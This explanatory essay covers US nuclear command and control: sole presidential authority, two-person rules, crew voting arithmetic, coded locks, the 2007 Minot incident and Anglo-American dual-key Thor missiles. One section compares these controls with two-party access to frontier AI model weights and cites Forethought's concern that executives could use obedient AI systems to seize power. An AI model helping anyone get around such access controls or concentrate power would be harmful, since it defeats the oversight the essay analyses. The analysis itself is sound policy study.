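# Two-person rules and sole presidential authority over nuclear launch, and what they suggest for controlling access to frontier AI

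## Who may give an order and who must agree to it

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch, but at least two officers must act together to carry it out. The president may ask for advice but needs no one's concurrence, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress. Officers who work with land-based missiles, nuclear-armed aircraft or missile submarines work in pairs or larger teams and never launch alone, as PBS News Hour reported in an August 2017 broadcast on launch procedures.

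The crews work under a two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people to take part in a task, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. (The US military calls this the two-person concept.) The president's power to order a launch is called sole authority. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told PBS News Hour that there is "not a two-man rule at the very top", but that the president needs many people further down to carry out the decision. Critics of the system usually stress that nobody else has to approve the order, while its defenders stress that many people have to carry it out. Both are right, because approving an order is separate from carrying it out.

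### Deciding, authenticating, transmitting, executing

A nuclear launch involves four functions that different people perform. Popular accounts treat them as one when they describe the president as having a button or "the nuclear codes". Deciding means choosing whether to use nuclear weapons, and under which plan. Authentication means checking that an order comes from the person entitled to give it. Transmission means turning the decision into a message and getting it to the forces. Execution is what the crews then do with their missiles, submarines and aircraft.

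The military describes the process in roughly this way. General Robert Kehler, who commanded US nuclear forces as head of Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, described consultation, then transmission, then implementation in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). Authentication is easy to overlook in such lists. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, includes it in transmission by listing the communication of an authenticated presidential decision to the forces as one function of the command system.

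The president carries a card with a code that only confirms that the caller is the president, though many people suppose it fires the weapons (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). The codes that unlock the weapons are held exclusively in the Pentagon's war room and a few alternate command centers, according to Blair (2018) in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The president therefore has no physical means of carrying out a launch order, and the war room has no authority to use the codes on its own.

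Authentication also proves less than people tend to assume. A code check would expose an impostor, but the officer on the line would still not know whether the real president had misread a radar warning or ordered something unlawful. The launch crews compare codes in the message with codes in their own safes, and if the two match, they assume that the order began with the president. The match shows only that the message came from a command center, and only the center has checked who gave the order.

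According to Blair, the secretary of defense advises the president on a launch if asked but does not confirm the order, although many people believe the secretary must. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and so the president's chief military adviser, described his own role similarly in a 2021 memorandum that the Congressional Research Service summarizes. He placed himself in the "chain of communication" but outside the chain of command. He would join the conference that authenticates the order and make sure the president was fully informed, but the order did not require his agreement.

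### The chain from president to weapon

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) defines the command system as the people, equipment and systems that let a president make informed nuclear decisions and have them carried out in any circumstances. In outline, the system has five steps.

| Step | What happens | Whose agreement the step requires |
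|---|---|---|
| President | Chooses whether to strike and with which plan | The president's only |
| Command center | Checks the president's identity by a code | No one's; the staff check who is ordering, and need not approve what |
| Message | The center encrypts the order and sends it to the forces | No one's |
| Crew | Checks the message against codes in a safe, then launches | Both officers of a missile crew, and at least two crews; reportedly four people on a submarine |
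| Weapon | Stays locked until the crew enters a code | No one's, but the crew must wait for a code that it does not hold |

The message in the middle row is the emergency action message, reportedly only about 150 characters long. It names the strike plan and the launch time, and it carries the codes that authenticate it and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that it can be transmitted as little as one minute after the president's order, and Blair estimates a couple of minutes. The system's designers did not intend for the order to be debated, and neither estimate leaves time for it.

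A launch requires more than one person's agreement only at the fourth step. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each. When both members of a crew turn their keys and switches together, they send what Air Force Global Strike Command calls a launch vote, and votes from any two crews launch the missiles. Either officer can block their own crew's vote by doing nothing, but Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch.

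Arrangements of this kind follow a k-of-n rule, in which any k of n designated people or crews must agree. Under a two-of-five rule, a single crew can neither start a launch nor prevent one, and if an attack destroys three crews, the other two can still launch. Raising k makes a wrongful launch harder because more people must join in it, but it also means that fewer refusals or casualties are enough to stop a proper one. Raising n while keeping k fixed lets the system withstand more losses, but it also gives a plotter more potential accomplices.

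A two-person rule can apply at the top of a hierarchy as well as the bottom. In *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, surveys what outsiders know of other countries' arrangements. He reports a common belief that in Russia the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a satchel that can authorize a strike, and that at least two of the three must authorize it. It is not publicly known whether the president must be one of the two. If any two are enough, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff could order a strike without the president. If the president must be one of them, the other two can block a strike, but only by both refusing consent.

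### Always and never

Requiring a second person's consent seems to add safety with little downside, and the United States does so nearly everywhere in its nuclear forces except for the president's decision to launch. The main engineering reason for this exception is what Feaver calls the always/never dilemma, which he described to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017.

The "always" requirement comes from deterrence. Feaver (2017) argues in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that an adversary has to believe the United States could strike back even with only minutes to decide or after a devastating attack. If a well-designed first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, the adversary would have a powerful reason to strike early in a crisis. Feaver says a system that fails in this way fails "impotent", which he considers worse than failing safe.

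Nuclear weapons must "never" be used by accident or without authorization, because one detonation might start an escalation that threatens civilization. Much of the hardware exists to meet this requirement. Sensors inside a warhead prevent it from detonating unless it has gone through the spin, fall and change of altitude of a real flight, so dropping it on a runway does not set it off. Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent a thief or a rogue officer from using a weapon without a code held elsewhere.

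A measure that helps valid orders get through can also make unauthorized orders easier to issue. The clearest example is predelegation, the practice of authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders held such authority, according to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Predelegation allows a launch even if an enemy kills the president or cuts the telephone lines. But it works only if commanders already have everything that a valid order requires, so they could also issue an unauthorized order that looks authorized to everyone below them.

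If a launch order required the consent of a second official, a reckless launch would happen only if both people made the wrong decision. But a proper order would also depend on the second official being alive, reachable, able to prove his or her identity, and persuaded in the time available. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that detection and transmission would leave the president less than ten minutes. According to Blair, in exercises and in real alerts over missile launches by North Korea and other countries, the call to an emergency conference often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, and the president was left with only the head of Strategic Command. Under the present rules, the president can still order a launch without their advice. If the consent of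 one of the missing advisers had been required, the country would have been unable to respond.

An enemy might also target the second person. Wellerstein acknowledges this risk and suggests letting one person decide under conditions fixed beforehand. That helps, but somebody must declare that the conditions have been met, and a president in a hurry would be tempted to declare it.

How much harm the added risk of failure does depends on the situation. If warheads are already in the air, losing fifteen minutes may be decisive. If the president is considering first use, meaning using nuclear weapons before an adversary has, there may be days to find the second official, and a delay may do little harm. Feaver told the senators that there is no single optimal solution, and that the right one changes with technology and with the country's adversaries.

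The dilemma as he states it also leaves out disastrous orders from the president. "Never" covers accidents and unauthorized use, but a president's order is authorized by definition, so a system could satisfy "never" perfectly and still carry out a disastrous one. The history explains this omission. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that past reforms, including sole authority, aimed to stop rogue commanders and mistakes by crews, while today's proposals aim to stop an unwise first strike. Requiring a second person to agree to the president's order would extend "never" to a kind of wrongful use that the original designers mostly left to the president's judgment.

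A general could give that second consent, but a general's veto would be hard to reconcile with civilian control, which Feaver and Geers name as a third requirement of the system. Wellerstein answers that civilian authority need not belong to one civilian, since an order could require two. That seems right, and it means that civilian control is not a reason to have a single decider, though Wellerstein's point doesn't answer the arguments from speed and deterrence.

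### The same problem at an AI company

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to face a similar problem. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the refusals and monitoring that the developer builds around the public product. For this reason, developers have adopted two-party control, under which a second person must approve a request for access to the weights.

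A developer can use a new model for research, including research on the next model, as soon as training ends, before anyone can buy it and while outsiders may not know it exists. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how chief executives or officials could claim exclusive use of the newest systems on grounds of security or productivity. If the model speeds up AI research, a modest lead could grow into a large one.

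Most security rules are designed to guard against outsiders and junior staff. Forethought worries about the people who run the company, who could in the extreme case use frontier AI systems to seize political power. It argues that leaders have always needed the cooperation of other people, who can refuse, but that an executive with enough capable and obedient AI systems might not need them. Feaver's reassurance that the president cannot carry out a launch decision alone might then not apply to such an executive. Forethought's April 2025 report ties the danger to AI much more capable than the systems of that time, and recommends security that holds even against senior executives.

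A consent requirement for a president or chief executive is harder to design than a two-person rule for a missile crew. The crew did not write its rule and cannot repeal it, and someone else holds the unlocking code. A president or chief executive may be able to change the rule, dismiss the person whose consent it requires, or tell an engineer to build a way around it. Whether any consent requirement can bind the person at the top is an open question.

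## Two-person control of weapons and launch crews

Below the president, the two-person rule covers far more people than the officers who turn launch keys. Mechanics, couriers and loading crews work under it every day, mostly on tasks unrelated to firing a weapon.

The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) says the rule is meant to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone person to do something wrong to a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. (Surety is the military's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure, reliable and under control. A critical component is a part, such as a missile's coding equipment, that needs protection because tampering with it could affect the weapon.) The U.S. Air Force's earlier *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) set a stronger goal, which was to make sure that a lone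 person could not do such a thing at all. The newer wording looks more accurate, since a second person makes a wrongful act harder and riskier but not impossible.

### Who counts as the second person

A team needs at least two people whom a commander has authorized, and a supervisor must verify that each of them meets five conditions. Each must hold a current certification of reliability, know the task's surety requirements, have completed surety training, have the task as an assigned duty, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. The other conditions would achieve little without the last, because someone with a top-secret clearance but no technical knowledge could watch a technician all day without noticing a wrong step. A member who notices a wrong act must act at once to stop it and then report it.

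The rule applies in what the Air Force calls no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. A violation occurs when a lone person in the zone has had a chance to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touched nothing, so nobody has to establish intent. Team members may briefly lose sight of each other if neither could do any harm in that time. A third member of a team may use a lavatory inside the zone if nobody could reach the weapon from there.

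Some pairs do not satisfy the two-person rule. Two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team, and a guard who controls entry to the zone cannot partner with someone inside it. The Air Force also bars people with access to Sigma 14, a restricted category of Energy Department weapons information, from any team that could reach a weapon, so that no one has both the knowledge and the physical access. An unqualified visitor needs an escort of two qualified people, both able to recognize a wrong act.

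The Air Force permits departures from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, though a war-plan exercise does not count. It also forbids anyone with interim certification to fly a single-seat aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, so a fully certified pilot presumably may. Such a pilot has no partner to object, so protection against misuse has to come from screening and the coded lock on the weapon.

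Locks can also enforce the two-person rule when nobody is present. One approved way to store critical components is in a vault with either two locks that no single person can open or one lock that needs two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors send signals to a staffed post elsewhere, so two people don't have to stay with the components while the vault is locked.

### Screening people and removing them

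The Defense Department certifies reliability through the Personnel Reliability Program, which determines who may work with nuclear weapons. An official reviews the candidate's security investigation, personnel file and health records and interviews the candidate, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). All candidates face drug testing, and people in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations.

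The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) makes one person, the commander, "exclusively accountable" for deciding whether someone is fit for duty. The commander must keep observing that person after certification. The Air Force tests every certified service member for drugs each calendar year. Members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and staying silent may cast doubt on a member's own reliability.

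At the end of 2016 the program covered 10,603 people, including 5,919 in the Air Force and 3,880 in the Navy, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), an audit for Congress. A separate Air Force program covered another 36,464 people who guard bases and weapons. Grounds for removal include medical problems, debts a person cannot or will not pay, unexplained wealth, crime, drug or alcohol misuse, and security violations.

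A commander alone can suspend a person from nuclear duties temporarily. Decertification ends the person's eligibility, and a second, more senior official must approve it. The Air Force treats neither as a punishment, because people would hide their problems if admitting them wrecked their careers. Suspensions can be routine. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), an account of how Minuteman crews work, gives the example of a medicine whose label warns against operating machinery. An officer who takes it comes off duty until the treatment ends. Commanders have lost their jobs for running the program badly.

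Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from an Air Force missile wing, that this program's reliability screening removes both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The second kind of screening serves the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, and it means that the officers on duty have been selected partly for their willingness to launch when ordered. The president goes through no such screening, since the program applies only to the Defense Department and its contractors.

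### A Minuteman launch from the crew's side

Two officers, a crew commander and a deputy, normally watch over ten Minuteman IIIs, the US land-based nuclear missile, from an underground launch control center. When they take over from the previous crew, they check the seals on the launch panels and switches for tampering. They count the launch keys and authentication documents, return them to a safe, and close it with two combination locks, one for each officer, so that neither can get at the keys alone. Crews also send a daily test command to every missile to confirm that they could still block a launch.

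In the early years of Minuteman, both officers had to stay awake for the whole shift, which suggests that later crews could take turns sleeping. A sleeping officer cannot detect anything, so the safe and the seals have to provide some of the protection that a waking partner would.

A launch order begins with an alarm and a coded message over a loudspeaker. The officers open the safe, authenticate the message against a sealed card, and take one key each. They enter the number of the strike plan, which switches the missiles from their peacetime targets in the open ocean to the plan's targets. They then unlock the missiles with codes from the message.

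The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the last steps of the launch procedure at Delta One, a former Minuteman launch center that is now part of a historic site. The officers strapped themselves into their chairs, and the commander read out the code one character at a time while the deputy checked and repeated each one. They then turned their keys together. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both. According to Wiese, crews today have to turn a key and three other switches at the same time, which takes four hands.

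After the crew casts its launch vote, its missiles stay in their silos until a second vote arrives from another launch center or an airborne command post. Blair estimates that a crew can finish its checklist in little more than a minute. Missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, according to Knight-Boyle, and nobody can recall or disarm them after that.

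### How many refusals it takes

A launch needs votes from only two of a squadron's five crews, so the effect of refusals depends on how they are distributed among the crews. If six officers refuse but make up three whole crews, the other two crews can still launch, as Knight-Boyle points out. Four officers in four different crews can stop the launch by refusing, because only one complete crew remains and it has only one vote.

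Six refusals usually stop a launch. Of the 210 ways to pick six officers out of ten, only ten fill three crews exactly, leaving two crews complete. In the other 200, at most one crew remains complete and the vote fails. Seven refusals always stop the launch, five stop it in 192 of 252 possible combinations, four in 80 of 210, and three never do.

These counts treat every combination as equally likely, which overstates the refusers' chances of blocking a launch. Two officers in the same crew are likely to make the same choice, and once one has refused, the other's refusal blocks nothing more. The airborne command post weakens the refusers further, because its vote can replace a missing second vote from the crews below ground. According to Wiese, the missiles also have a mode in which they accept launch commands by radio from the aircraft, in case all the crews below ground are compromised.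 A crew can also try to inhibit a launch that others have ordered, but several other crews can override it. The ten officers of a squadron can therefore obstruct an order, but even together they can't be sure of stopping it.

On a submarine, the captain and executive officer open a safe to get the key needed for firing. The launch reportedly requires the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer, so any one of them can stop it by refusing, unless somebody can replace that person. The missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. Blair adds that if the order came without an earlier rise in alert, the submarine would surface to confirm that it was valid. Missile crews have a minute or two to act and no comparable pause.

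### The arithmetic of independent officers

A simple model shows what designers gain from these arrangements. Suppose that each officer obeys a valid order with probability q, independently of everyone else. A crew votes only if both officers obey, so it votes with probability q². The squadron launches unless it produces no votes or exactly one, which gives a launch probability of

1 − (1 − q²)⁵ − 5q²(1 − q²)⁴

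For a submarine that needs four people, the probability is q⁴.

| Chance that each officer obeys | Missile squadron launches | Submarine launches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | more than 0.999 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

Even if one officer in ten would refuse to launch, the squadron's missiles would still launch more than 99 times in 100, because the spare crews make up for the refusals. The submarine has no spare crew, so the same refusal rate would keep it from firing about a third of the time. The Navy presumably relies on its officers being much more dependable than that, or on replacements.

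Now suppose that each officer would join in a launch without an order with probability 0.001. The chance that both members of a crew would do so is one in a million, and the chance that two particular crews would do so is one in a trillion. Five crews make ten possible pairs, so the chance that any two crews act wrongly is about 1 in 100 billion. If one crew's vote were enough, the chance of a wrongful launch would be about 1 in 200,000. Requiring a second vote therefore makes a wrongful launch 500,000 times less likely, and at q = 0.9 it lowers the chance that a proper order succeeds by only about half a percentage point. On these assumptions, the k-of-n rule nearly resolves the always/never dilemma.

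The numbers are only illustrative, and the real ones are secret. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an instruction that Strategic Command released under freedom-of-information law. The command requires the services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and complete every step in time. The services test this with exercise messages and report the classified results each year. Hayes also points out that the command leaves this probability out of its main measure of weapon reliability, so outsiders can't tell how likely an order is to succeed from start to finish. Even a perfect exercise doesn't show what a crew would do if it believed the order was real.

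### Why officers are not independent

Multiplying small probabilities is valid only if the officers' failures are independent. Collusion is the simplest way they might not be. Suppose that when one member of a crew acts wrongly, the other does too one time in ten, perhaps because the first persuaded the second. The chance that a given crew acts wrongly rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The chance that at least two crews do so rises from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 million, even if the crews remain independent of each other. That is still small, but it is 10,000 times larger than before, even though each officer is just as reliable.

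The two officers in a missile crew have many chances to influence each other, and keeping their keys 12 feet apart does not prevent this. The same two usually serve together so that they learn to coordinate. They train as a pair in a simulator, and the commander teaches the deputy on the job during quiet hours underground. This helps them carry out a valid order smoothly. It probably also makes the deputy, who is junior and learns the job from the commander, less inclined to say that the commander is wrong.

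The crews' reliance on the same order is a more serious problem than officers sharing a room. As Blair describes it, the Pentagon sends one message directly to all the crews, and they act on it if the codes match. If a false order went out with valid codes, every crew would correctly find that the codes matched and vote to launch. If the chance of such an order were one in a million, the total risk would be at least about one in a million, or 100,000 times the figure from multiplying the officers' individual chances of failing. Adding a sixth crew, or a third officer to each crew, would barely reduce this risk, because they would all be checking the same codes.

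The officers' decisions to obey are correlated in the same way. The table's figure of 0.37 assumes ten separate decisions, each with even odds. If all ten officers think alike because they have the same training and knowledge of the world, they either all obey or all refuse, and the launch probability is 0.5. At q = 0.9, thinking alike lowers the launch probability from 0.99 to 0.9. An order that seemed absurd to everyone might therefore meet much more resistance than the model predicts. But the crews see a strike plan and some codes, which contain little that could seem absurd. For the same reason, it is doubtful that they could judge whether an order was legal.

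The two-person rule therefore protects best against a lone insider. It gives less protection against two people who trust each other, and almost none against a mistaken but authentic-looking order sent to every crew.

### When several checks failed at once

The best-documented failure, in August 2007, involved custody of weapons rather than an attempted launch. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and was supposed to remove their nuclear warheads first. On August 30, a B-52 bomber took off carrying twelve of the missiles on two racks of six, and the six on one rack still had their warheads inside.

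In its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, traced the error to a change of plan. It found that staff at Minot had swapped one rack for another on the movement plan but not in the documents that crews used for their daily work, so nobody had prepared one of the racks that those documents listed. The crew that opened the storage building should have checked every missile but did not do so properly. The crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should each then have checked the payload again, but none of them followed the procedure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the aircrew inspected only one of the two racks, which happened to be the one without warheads.

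The weapons then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew came to unload them, followed the procedure and found the warheads. During that time nobody applied the two-person rule to them, because nobody knew they were nuclear weapons.

The groups making the four successive checks all believed the missiles were harmless, and a later group had little reason to look hard at something an earlier group had already passed. Their errors were therefore not independent. If they had been, and each group missed a loaded missile one time in 100, all four would miss it only once in 100 million movements. The groups also shared bad habits. The Defense Science Board found that crews had gradually simplified the work to save time and had begun later steps before the first check was complete. Some people thought an instruction to "verify" the payload did not require physically looking at it.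 The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signature by serial number each time bomber weapons changed hands, although it kept that requirement for the warheads of land-based missiles.

The crew that caught the error belonged to a different base and did not share Minot's routine. This is one case, and Barksdale had its own nine-hour gap, but it fits the arithmetic, in which a check is more useful when the person making it has different habits and information from the previous checker.

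Investigators disagreed somewhat about how much the incident revealed. The U.S. Air Force, in its *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008), judged its nuclear surety sound but in need of strengthening, and blamed a decline in attention and experience since 1991. The Defense Science Board agreed that attention had declined but was harsher. It pointed out that the Pentagon had received credible warnings of decline for at least a decade and had done little about them, and it thought the same weaknesses could have had much worse consequences. The Board has the better case, because routine inspections had failed to detect that crews were no longer following the procedures. The military had also mistakenly shipped classified missile components to Taiwan, which makes it unlikely that the problem was confined to one base.

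Inspectors responded with closer scrutiny. Further incidents involving the nuclear forces and their senior leaders led to two reviews in 2014. According to GAO, the reviewers found that the reliability program had become too complex, and that frequent, intrusive inspections had made units care more about passing the next inspection than about whether their people were reliable. The Joint Staff has since told inspectors to spend less time auditing the program's records and more time asking people what they would do in a given situation.

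## Coded locks and keys held by two governments

A coded lock guards against collusion, which a two-person rule does little to prevent. A higher headquarters keeps the code, so the crew can't use the weapon even if all its members want to.

In the earlier example of colluding Minuteman officers, the chance that two crews would launch without an order was about 1 in 10 million. Suppose the crews also need a code from a command center, and the chance that someone there wrongly supplies it is 1 in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance of such a launch falls to about 1 in 10 billion. The lock would not stop a launch mistakenly ordered by the center, because the center would send the code with the order.

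American engineers developed the first of these locks, the permissive action links, mainly because of worries about allies.

### American weapons on allied aircraft

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the United States kept roughly 3,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, and few of them had locks. These figures come from a New Yorker article by the journalist Eric Schlosser, excerpted in Isegoria's *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’*. Many of the weapons were meant for the aircraft and missiles of other NATO countries. Kennedy's military adviser, General Taylor, told him in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* that the executive branch accepted that a president could not legally transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or an agreement approved by Congress. The weapons therefore had to stay in American custody, even when they were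 mounted on a German aircraft.

In practice, a single soldier could have custody of the weapons. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in late 1960 with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one base, Agnew saw German fighter-bombers armed with American nuclear weapons and guarded by one young American. According to Gizmodo, Agnew later recalled asking what the guard would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The guard was unsure, and Agnew advised shooting at the weapons.

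The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962) records a closed meeting that September at which Representative Chet Holifield, who led the committee, described its alarm. He said American custody had become "just a token custody". He worried about sabotage and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with a shaky government, and mentioned the recent attempt to kill the French president, Charles de Gaulle. He also thought Congress was being misled, since most members believed the custody law was being followed. During the inspection, Agnew had suggested a remedy, an electronic device with a master control in American hands.

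Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, began working on the idea. Meanwhile, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

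1. stop a single deranged person;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or actual combat;
4. keep a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

He thought existing measures already met the first aim in part. The last required a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, which engineers could not yet build. The available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and deter troops tempted to act without orders.

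Wiesner priced five programs. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would cost $2.9 million. The largest covered every American nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands in Europe, including those assigned to American forces, and would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the largest. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the highest national priority.

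Wiesner pointed out in his memorandum that any level of command could hold the code. If the American officer guarding the weapon held it, Wiesner wrote, the weapon would be as ready for use as it was without a lock. By the same reasoning, the lock would not restrain that officer. How much a lock restrains a crew depends on who holds the code, and an observer can't learn that by looking at the weapon.

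### What the locks do

*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) is a public account of how the devices developed. The first electromechanical versions used four-digit codes, and later ones used longer codes of up to twelve digits. Typically two people each hold part of the code, so a two-person rule applies at the weapon as well.

Later versions of the lock limit the number of wrong tries. Versions from the 1980s accept different codes for different groups of weapons, so a headquarters can unlock some and keep the rest locked. They also accept training codes, which let a crew practice the procedure without arming a weapon. If someone tampers with the weapon, the lock may disable it, which partly meets Wiesner's fourth aim.

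### Commanders feared being disarmed

General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about to take command of NATO forces, told Holifield's committee why the military objected to the locks. He accepted that they were useful on weapons that foreigners might get hold of, but questioned whether to install them at all on weapons strictly in American hands. He warned that "we can be disarmed, in effect," by a device adopted in a hurry. Communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous, he said, and an explosion that destroyed a headquarters could leave American troops with weapons they could not use.

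Holifield shared this concern. His committee had wanted locks against saboteurs and spies in allied countries, and he thought Kennedy's program went too far in covering weapons on American ships. He also had evidence that the communications were poor. The inspectors had found that one base's link to NATO's commander in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

Wiesner had already given part of the answer. A code can travel wherever an order to fire can, and troops need to receive an order anyway if anyone is to control them. A lock therefore hardly hinders an ordered launch when the code comes in the same message as the order. It makes a difference when no message arrives and the troops would otherwise have fired, either by breaking the rules or because they had been given authority in advance (predelegation).

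Lemnitzer's fear was reasonable only for the second kind of case, but that case was real in 1962, and it is the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. Wiesner answered that headquarters could release the codes to the field if circumstances demanded, which would restore the earlier readiness. But headquarters would have to release them before the enemy destroyed headquarters itself, and after that the locks would no longer restrain the troops who held the codes.

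### Two keys for one missile

An older arrangement divided control between governments. Under an agreement signed in February 1958, the United States supplied Britain with 60 Thor missiles, which could carry a 1.44-megaton warhead about 1,500 miles. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, describe a system in which British crews operated the missiles, American officers kept custody of the warheads, and each government sent orders down its own chain of command. At the launch site, a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

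Britain could therefore keep the missile on the ground by withholding its key. If the United States withheld its key, the British might still launch the missile, but its warhead would not be armed.

The agreement called for a "joint decision" by the two governments. According to *A matter of joint decision*, a separate understanding, the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, set out how they would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces with American warheads. The keys gave the promise of consultation some physical backing. Under attack from the Labour opposition, British ministers had asked during the talks for wording that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

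Twigge and Scott consider Britain's ability to block a launch close to absolute, because only one American serviceman took part and he could hardly have run the launch alone. The American ability to block one was weaker. In 1960 a British officer armed a Thor by accident, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that thinking of ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently in order to find flaws. The United States never fitted permissive action links to the Thors, and Twigge and Scott don't rule out that British crews could have armed them in a crisis, though there is no sign that any crew considered doing so.

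The American key was also weaker than a code because it was at the launch site. A British crew acting against orders would have had to get past one American with a key, but with a coded lock it would have needed the code from a distant headquarters.

The two governments had already given up another safeguard, their original plan to store the warheads apart from the missiles. Under that plan, the missiles would have taken 24 to 57 hours to get ready. With warheads attached, they took 15 minutes, and in May 1960 the governments decided to attach them. Secretary of State Christian Herter heard the objection that holding one of two keys was a strange kind of exclusive custody, since Britain held the other key and could claim the same.

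The keys controlled only the launch itself, so neither government could use its key to stop preparations for one. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Britain's bomber force, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 Thor missiles ready to fire within 15 minutes. He apparently did so without consulting the Americans, though American officers at the sites would have known. An adversary watching those preparations might have been alarmed.

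### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The most famous story about these locks is Blair's allegation, in a 2004 essay, that the Air Force kept the unlocking code of every Minuteman missile in the United States at eight zeros until 1977. Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service. If he was right, the crews all knew the code and the lock did not restrain them. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the military replied that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

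Blair (2015) answered with quotations from the Air Force's own documents. According to a technical manual from June 1973, the eight code switches in the launch center were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist in that manual includes a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering a code. The March 1978 manual adds a code-entry step. Between those dates, according to an official history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, the command removed the enabling code from the launch centers to end their "independent launch capability". From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order.

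The switch setting proves little, because the dials could have rested at zero in peacetime. The missing checklist step is better evidence, and it is consistent with Blair's memory that the switches stayed at zero during a launch. The Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* (2014) quotes Schlosser as writing that more than one source had told him the code was the same everywhere. Elliott also repeats the story, but took it from Blair.

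The military may still be literally right about the zeros. The 1973 manual, as Blair quotes it, says that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to another panel. Perhaps the equipment stored a different code and the zeros were only a dial setting that released it, but the documents Blair quotes don't show whether it did.

Where the code was kept matters more than whether it was all zeros. If Strategic Air Command's history is right, the code was in the launch centers until 1977, so the crews had everything they needed to launch. According to Blair, the Air Force told Congress that crews in the 1970s already had to receive a code before they could launch. The command's own history contradicts that for the years before 1977, so Blair has much the stronger case on the main point.

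His account is less well supported for the early years. His service and the manual both date from the 1970s, while his claim goes back to 1962. He also accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 order, but that order covered weapons in NATO commands, not missiles in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on locks for Minuteman until it had a feasibility study, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

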